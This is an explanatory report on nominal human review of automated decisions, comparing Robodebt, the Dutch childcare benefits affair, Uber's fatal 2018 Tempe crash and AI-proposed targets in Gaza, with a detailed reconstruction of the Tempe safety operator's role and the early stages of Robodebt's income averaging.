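# Nominal human review of automated decisions: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the Tempe crash and AI-generated targets in Gaza

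## What it takes for a human reviewer to change an automated decision

Public agencies, armies and companies use automated systems to calculate debts, flag suspicious benefit claims, propose targets and drive cars. Many keep a person in the process who can, at least formally, override the system, meaning replace or stop what it proposed or was doing. Nominal review is human review that exists on paper but has little or no power to change the outcome. Critics have alleged nominal review, or something close to it, in four scandals. In each, people were involved to some degree in a decision that went wrong, but they did not prevent the harm.

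Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Its system divided the income a person had reported to the tax office evenly across fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings in each one, a method called income averaging. Officers had once checked income discrepancies, but the scheme's online phase left most of that work to the software and the recipients. The government demanded money from people who did not owe it. The royal commission into the scheme described an "extremely rigid" set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

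In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning risk classification model that scored applications for childcare benefit and sent those with high scores to a civil servant for manual review. According to Amnesty International, the civil servant received no information about why an application had scored high. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and families fell into debt or lost their homes.

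In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator was looking away from the road for an extended period as the car approached the woman.

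In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds reviewing a target proposed by an AI system before approving it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), relying on the journalist Yuval Abraham and Human Rights Watch, also reports that the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. Civilians allegedly died in strikes that nobody had properly checked. The Israeli army disputes these accounts.

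### Case reviewers and standby supervisors

The people in these cases had one of two jobs. A case reviewer must approve or check each decision before it takes effect, as the Dutch civil servants and the Israeli officers did, so the decision is on hold until the reviewer acts. A standby supervisor, such as the Tempe operator, watches a system that keeps running unless they intervene, and is expected to step in only when it fails.

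Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the required approval a "gate" and the power to interrupt a "switch". They note that a well-known scale of automation levels puts a machine that acts if the human approves one step below a machine that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine control, but it also changes the meaning of the human's silence from refusal to consent. Engineers and lawyers usually say the human is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

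The obvious danger for someone who sees a score or a recommendation before forming a view is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. The danger for a standby supervisor is automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB used this term in its findings on Tempe. The two overlap in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system performs well, and that if nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists have called "learned carelessness". Both failings can occur while the person keeps formal authority, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) stresses. *Automation bias in the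 AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) counts the design of the system and the setting of its use among the causes, alongside the person's own psychology.

The label of nominal review fits the four cases unequally. It fits the Dutch civil servants best, if Amnesty's description holds, and it fits the Israeli officers to the extent that the anonymous accounts are true. In Tempe, where a private company was testing a product, the operator had the car's controls in front of her and was physically able to change the outcome. Whether anyone could reasonably expect a person in that seat to stay ready to do so remains an open question. The label also fits Robodebt awkwardly, because the scheme's online phase largely removed the officer instead of keeping a powerless one. Some people still processed debts or heard complaints afterwards, but what they could have changed is a separate question from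 what a civil servant with a flagged file could have changed.

### The five parts of capacity to intervene

A person can intervene when they have the information, time, authority, skill and incentive needed to override a wrong output. In everyday life, people often lack one of these.

| Part | What the reviewer needs | An everyday example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The grounds for the output, and evidence to test it against | A bank clerk's screen shows "declined" and no reason, so the clerk cannot tell a bad risk from a typing error |
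| Time | Long enough to look, judge and act | A proofreader has ten minutes for a whole book |
| Authority | The right to override, and the practical means to make it stick | A cashier sees that the till has charged the wrong price, but only the manager's key can correct it |
| Skill | The ability to recognise a wrong output and to know what should replace it | Someone who reads no Portuguese signs off a machine translation into Portuguese |
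| Incentive | A reason to want the right result, and no penalty for insisting on it | A ticket inspector who earns a bonus for every fine listens to a passenger's explanation |

This is a working list for comparing the four cases, not an established standard. It is closest to a passage in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), which uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers remain in the loop procedurally but lack "time, expertise, evidence, authority, or incentives". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, covers many of the same points in its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the EDPS's conditions include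 access to all necessary information, suitable expertise and intentions, and authority to act "without fear of repercussions".

Sterz and colleagues use a different set of conditions. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power (they can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and about what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority and fitting intentions to incentive, while epistemic access covers both information and skill. Time is not a separate condition, because a lack of it weakens the others. A reviewer with only seconds to act may fail to understand a warning, or may understand it but be unable to press the button in time.

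Self-control is the one condition that the five-part list does not capture well. Sterz and colleagues define it as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes sustaining attention. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Such a person might have all five items on the list and still miss the moment when they need to intervene. The omission matters little for case reviewers but a good deal for the Tempe crash, where automation complacency has to be considered alongside the list.

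Sterz and colleagues also distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, which helps to separate authority from incentive. A stop button that does not work is a pseudo-option, as is a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default. A working stop button is a real option even if pressing it would halt a whole production line. By the same reasoning, an official who may overrule a system but has to file a report each time has authority but may lack incentive. A wider mandate would not help that official, so the two problems need different remedies.

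All five are matters of degree, and how much of each a reviewer needs depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues therefore leave terms such as "sufficient knowledge" deliberately vague. Someone who checks university applications may need only the power to disregard a recommendation, while someone beside a factory robot needs a way to stop it at once.

### Why institutions add a person

Courts, welfare offices and police departments apply general policy to individual people, and governments have long struggled to balance rules and discretion in this work. Fixed rules treat everyone alike but handle unusual circumstances badly. Officials with discretion can respond to those circumstances, but they risk making biased or arbitrary decisions. Algorithms push decisions toward fixed rules. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that adding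 a person appears to offer the benefits of both, with the machine providing consistency and accuracy while the person catches errors and considers the individual.

There are other motives besides this one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the human in the loop partly to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the human is there to authorise consequential acts. These origins match the standby supervisor and the case reviewer fairly closely. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) includes public trust among the things human overseers are supposed to deliver. Trust in turn encourages people and organisations to adopt AI, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* identifies encouraging adoption as one of the aims behind the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act.

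Some reasons for adding a human reviewer are less creditable. EU data-protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution can benefit from adding a person who does very little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice with greenwashing, since a supplier advertises a human in the loop without specifying what that human does. A person can also stand in for a safeguard that the engineers left out. The NTSB found that Uber's system was designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of an imminent collision, and relied on the operator to act.

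### Green's objection, and the reply

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen stressed that a human must keep discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that they all assume people can oversee algorithms, and he argued that most of the research contradicts this. Part of his explanation is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the staff to judge the quality of the algorithm's predictions, which is harder than making their own.

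Green also thinks that the policies' requirements contradict each other. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a tool that may not change any is useless.

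Green argues that if human oversight does not work, a policy that relies on it makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame to people lower in the organisation. He cites Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a faulty facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds that the people who chose to use the system were chiefly responsible. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to obtain democratic approval before using it.

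Others reply that oversight fails when institutions improvise it but can work when they design it. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, though they describe the overall evidence as mixed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) concede that poor arrangements give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. They propose making oversight an assigned job with training, suitable tools and time, and supporting the person who reviews single cases with others who look for patterns across many. In its checklist for human intervention, the EDPS (2026) also says that effectiveness depends on design and implementation. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test whether reviewers can really change outcomes, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

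Green and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Green allows that better design might help, and mentions asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. His opponents do not claim that having a human present is enough. They disagree about what to assume when nobody has tested a given arrangement, and here Green's position is stronger, because a framework that lists the conditions for good oversight is no evidence that any agency has met them. His stronger claim, that training and design are unlikely to fix the problem, needs more support than examples of badly equipped reviewers. How a civil servant performs when never told why they were given a file is little evidence of what a well-informed one would do. His point about legitimacy holds either way, since an unjust policy remains unjust even when an excellent reviewer applies it accurately.

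### What kind of record exists for each case

The Tempe investigators had vehicle data and video from a camera facing the operator, so they could time her actions to hundredths of a second. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases of what a person did, but it cannot establish what the company had led her to expect of the car. The Robodebt inquiry heard sworn testimony from witnesses who could explain what they knew and what their managers had told them, but they spoke from memory and some had reputations to protect.

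The parliamentary and regulatory files on the Dutch affair are good evidence of how the model worked and which rules bound the staff, but weaker evidence of how a civil servant handled a flagged application on an ordinary day. For Gaza, the public has mainly journalists' reports of what anonymous insiders said, and the army's denials. Readers don't know who the insiders are and have no system logs to compare with their accounts. The figure of twenty seconds therefore has much weaker support than a reading from the Tempe car, though it looks just as exact.

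## Crash investigation: the safety operator in Tempe

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. Uber tested it on an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe at speeds of up to 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat. On the evening of the crash, 18 March 2018, that employee was Rafaela Vasquez, who had worked for the company since June 2017. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

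The car was on its second loop when Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. Besides the car's data and the video of Vasquez, the NTSB later obtained Vasquez's phone records and a log of everything she did on the car's tablet computer.

### The last six seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The car had ample room to stop but did not, because the system never correctly identified her or predicted her path. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary.

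Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It reclassified Herzberg many times, so it never built up the record of movement that would have shown her walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The table combines the NTSB's timeline with its analysis of the video.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class and predicted path | What the car and Vasquez did |
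|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, no path | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Car comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | No response |
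| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's way | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's way | Steering around her is no longer possible; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's way | Vasquez looks up |
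| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's way | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its route. Vasquez looked up well before the alert sounded, so the alert could not have drawn her attention to the road.

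### How the design made her the main safeguard

The one-second delay was a deliberate feature called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the system detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that such a pause may be technically reasonable in an experimental system.

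The operator received no signal when the one-second suppression of braking began. The alert came only when the suppression ended, by which time the car had travelled about another 60 feet. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which drew on documents released before the final report, described the system as alerting the driver during the suppression, but the final report contradicts this.

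If the car could still avoid the collision at that point within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded the alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Only the operator could brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

The Volvo's factory-installed system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems issued them.

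Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the video, assuming that nobody in the car reacted. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. According to the NTSB, the system could protect a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun. But an independent test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, supports the simulation's result. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle,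 and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have at least made the impact much less severe, though the figure of 17 out of 20 is less certain.

With these protections gone or restricted, the operator was what the NTSB called the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber expected her to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. She could hardly have known about a misclassification, since the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it. To judge whether the car had detected a pedestrian, she had to watch the road and see whether the car slowed.

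### What Vasquez was doing

The camera recorded Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards that spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first loop. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

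Records from a video-streaming service show that her account was playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The law firm Jones Day (2019), citing a police report, identifies the show as "The Voice".

Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse, that her company phone had been on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The video contradicts her statement about her own phone, and the tablet's log shows that she had not touched the tablet for the previous 19 minutes. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023).

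According to Fox News, her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the programme played. This explanation is harder to rule out, because the streaming records show that the programme was on but not whether she was watching it or only listening, and the camera did not capture the phone's screen. But it leaves open why she was looking at the console if, as she had said, her company phone was on the passenger seat.

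If the lawyers are right, Vasquez was distracted by work instead of entertainment, which would affect how much blame she deserves. But on either account, she was looking away from the road for about five of the last six seconds.

### Two to four seconds

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Police tests had shown that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. An operator would have needed to brake within 3.5 seconds of the radar first detecting Herzberg, or within 1.9 seconds of the car reaching the straight, when she had just entered the neighbouring lane. The 1.9-second figure is fairer because the car was still in a curve when the radar first detected her, and the investigators noted that drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their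 own lane.

Even that may be too strict. The investigators appear to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground each second. The distance needed to stop is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 44 mph and the 0.92 g that police measured, that is roughly 70 feet, which the car would cover in little more than a second without braking. An operator who first saw Herzberg as the car left the curve therefore had about two and a half seconds to start braking, ignoring the moment that brakes take to reach full force. Volvo's simulation also showed that she did not need to bring the car to a complete stop.

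Herzberg's visibility is less certain. Four days after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothing beside the road with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the Volvo at 5 mph, saw the first from 637 feet, but knew that someone would be there and had plenty of time to look. Better evidence comes from NTSB investigators, who found nothing blocking the view and judged that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough. They also warned that the car's video, in which she appears only two seconds before impact, made the road look darker than it was.

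Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, rejects the finding in *Death By Uber 4*. (He is not the Ben Green who studied policies on human oversight.) He argues that the poor light, Herzberg's dark clothes and bicycle, her approach from the side and the unlikely place where she crossed would have slowed anyone's response. He adds that a person who has been supervising a reliable machine reacts more slowly than a driver. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

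That claim is stronger than his own summary supports. He says at different points that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg, that many or most would have, and that very few supervisors would have avoided her. If even a substantial minority would have braked in time, looking away removed a real chance of saving her. He also argues that Vasquez could expect the car to ask her to take over in good time, but Uber had trained her to monitor the road continuously and intervene without waiting for a request. His point that reactions slow after a long spell of monitoring is more persuasive, because the NTSB did not allow for this when it calculated the time available to an attentive person.

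About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. This single, routine handover is only a rough guide to her own response time, and she might have moved faster in an emergency. Still, it suggests that an alert at the start of action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late to prevent the collision. An alert when the system first failed to settle on what the object was could have given her enough time.

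### Whether anyone could have kept watching

For those few seconds, Vasquez had most of what an operator needs to intervene. She had the authority to act and working controls. She also had at least three weeks of training, including exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience as factors. The information she needed was visible through the windscreen, and an alert person would have had enough time to act on it, though not much.

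Being alert at the right moment was much harder. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode according to the NTSB, or 72 times according to Marc Green, because the crash happened on her 73rd run. The investigators wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cited research in which people missed more failures when a system rarely failed. The board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), makes a similar point in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony for the Senate, where he writes that drivers of partly automated cars often become disengaged for short or long periods.

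This is consistent with the finding about the 2 to 4 seconds, which concerns what an attentive person could have done at a particular moment rather than how likely a person in this job is to be attentive. Together, the two points mean that Uber relied on a safeguard that worked only some of the time. An operator who watched the road for 95 per cent of a shift would be doing very well by ordinary standards, but would still be unready for one emergency in twenty if emergencies came at random.

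The investigation did not establish how long a person can stay attentive while monitoring an automated car. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. It later reduced the limit to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The change suggests that the company had come to see the old limits as too long, but it does not measure human attention.

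Vasquez's own conduct is weak evidence on the question, because she put the phone in the console before she set off. Starting a television programme before a drive is a choice, unlike trying to watch the road and losing concentration after an hour of uneventful driving. The NTSB described her longest look down as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions could be true if months without incident had persuaded her that the programme was harmless. However, the published gaze figures cover only this trip. Blaming the car's reliability for her behaviour would require knowing whether she had watched the road more carefully on her first runs.

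### What Uber did to keep its operators attentive

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and the other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez, who had started as a tagger, began training to work alone on 25 October.

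The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, since she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also left her without a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her to pay attention. The change probably made violations less likely to be caught, too. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and managers usually reviewed the video only after someone had reported a possible problem, but an operator working alone had nobody in the car to report her.

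Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules listed using a phone while operating a vehicle among the offences that led to dismissal. Uber therefore knew of the problem before the crash. How common phone use was is unknown, because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation and the total number of checks is not known.

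The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever looked at video of Vasquez. She had no disciplinary record, and at the end of 2017 Uber gave her a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Her incentive to watch the road was therefore weak on an ordinary night. Herzberg's life depended on Vasquez's attention, and Vasquez could lose her job if someone caught her looking away, but nothing serious enough to enter her record had happened on 72 or 73 earlier runs.

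Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It enforced its drug-testing policy so loosely that Vasquez never took a test, even after the crash. Arizona did little to make up for this. It did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars, and according to IEEE Spectrum its committee for overseeing them met only twice.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. To keep the operator attentive, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. It also made the car less dependent on the operator by removing action suppression, allowing the car to brake hard even when it could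 not avoid a collision, and keeping Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. Uber had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own equipment.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, though only at the new, lower speeds. It also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, and the simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber stood to benefit from that result, and its engineers already knew exactly which event the software had to handle. The repair of the radar conflict is better evidence that the company could have provided more protection earlier, because it required no new discovery and gave the car a safeguard that worked whether or not the operator was looking.

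### Cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By regulation the board does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Most people who read the finding will nevertheless conclude that Vasquez was mainly to blame.

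Marc Green finds this ranking of causes astonishing, given how much of the report explains why people in Vasquez's position stop paying attention. He thinks the board followed a tradition in transport safety of ranking the last event before a crash first, which is usually something a driver or pilot did or failed to do. He points out that the board applied this rule inconsistently, since Herzberg's step into the road and the software's failure also came immediately before the impact. He gives more weight to the parties with the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. Uber had months to plan its tests and Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass, while Vasquez had a few seconds.

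He also calls automation complacency a circular explanation, because investigators infer the mental state from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. This objection is weak here because the NTSB had video of Vasquez looking away, so it did not need to infer from Herzberg's death that she was not monitoring the car. The NTSB's explanation of why she looked away is more open to his criticism, because it lacks any comparison with her earlier runs.

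The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the report but wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He called both Vasquez and Uber's managers complacent, the managers because they had removed the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well. The board's six recommendations also reflect a wider view of responsibility than its statement of probable cause, because it addressed them all to organisations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

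Marc Green and the board disagree less about prevention than he suggests. His case against ranking Vasquez first among the causes is good, because Uber could have expected an operator to look away eventually, and it controlled nearly everything that determined the consequences. But he goes too far in calling her behaviour inevitable. Although some inattention was inevitable over dozens of runs, she could have avoided streaming a television show, which Uber's own rules forbade.

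### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She then returned the case to Maricopa County, since clearing Uber had removed the conflict. Jones Day notes that her office gave no further explanation. Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death* reports that the letter also raised doubts about the collision video. The public therefore cannot tell whether Polk considered Uber's conduct lawful or merely too hard to prosecute.

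Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. According to Newsday, Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which meant a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, or how far Uber's design should reduce Vasquez's responsibility.

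The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone deforms in a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator takes the damage, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Ben Green similarly complains that human oversight shifts blame to people lower in an organisation, but Elish's term concerns the person nearest to the machine when it fails.

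The criminal case fits this description closely. Vasquez had no say in the decisions to suppress braking, to switch off Volvo's system or to remove the second operator. Prosecutors charged her and cleared the company that made those decisions. There is no evidence that Uber set out to use her as a shield, but Elish's concept does not require such a plan, since ordinary habits of assigning blame can produce the same outcome.

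Other consequences fit less well, because Uber was only partly protected. The Arizona State Law Journal reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. The NTSB also criticised the company publicly and at length. Vasquez alone faced criminal punishment, but she did not take all of the blame.

The hardest condition to apply is that the human must have little control over the system. Vasquez could not change how the car detected people or when it braked, but she could stop it whenever she chose. She had a great deal of control if that means the physical ability to override the car. She had much less if control also includes the ability to stay ready for a rare failure through months of uneventful driving, and Uber had done little to help her with that. Even under the second definition, she remains responsible for her phone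 use. An operator who had watched the road all evening and still missed Herzberg would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

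## Sworn evidence: the staff who processed Robodebt debts

The evidence about the officers who worked on Robodebt comes from the department's papers and from what the officers and their managers told a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Robodebt is the popular name for what Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's welfare benefits, calls the Income Compliance Program. When the scheme began, the agency was the Department of Human Services, which dealt with the public under the name Centrelink. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law.

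Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report on 7 July 2023. She had heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints her overview of the scheme. In her account, some officers handled each file themselves, while others answered the telephone after a computer had already raised the debt.

### The reviews before Robodebt

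Human Services had for years compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that recipients declared each fortnight. Each year it gave compliance officers about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer could legally require the employer to supply detailed pay records. Human Services decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

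An officer in that process could find that a discrepancy was not a debt and had the means to prove it. Holmes's overview is good evidence of these powers, but it gives little indication of how accurate officers were because it describes the procedure without measuring how well they followed it.

Even then, officers sometimes averaged a person's income, though seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable, according to a guide to the report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for senior officials and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. The department later relied heavily on the fact that averaging was an old practice, but using it without any supporting information was new.

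### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a financial year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights of the year, assigning A$1,000 to each. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. This rule's numbers are invented, but real benefits also fell once income passed a threshold.

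| Fortnights | Actual income in each | Averaged income in each | Benefit | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | None |
| 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | Full rate | A$450 each, A$5,850 in total |

The person owes nothing, yet the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850, and under Robodebt the department could add a 10 per cent penalty of A$585. The calculation uses the correct income for the year but gets the timing wrong, and the Social Security Act bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

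Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady throughout the period. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had supplied the exact dates, because A$26,000 spread over 13 fortnights of work is A$2,000 a fortnight, with zero for the rest of the year. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour, such as when someone claims benefit during a few weeks of unusually high pay.

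The department had tested the method before adopting it. In 2014, its analysts compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out properly by hand, and the two figures differed in just over 95 per cent of cases. A difference could be small or could go either way, so this is not the share of debts that were false.

### Averaging by hand, 2015 to 2016

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 in four versions, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists as a manual programme, the Online Compliance Intervention and two successors. Human Services first ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the department had assumed when it costed the measure. The royal commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end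 in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

The manual programme began on 1 July 2015. Officers still handled the cases, but the department now treated the employer's yearly figure as the main evidence of income. Officers could raise a debt on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. If the recipient did not reply, the department relied on that figure. The commission found that the department's use of averaging increased dramatically during this phase, before any online system existed.

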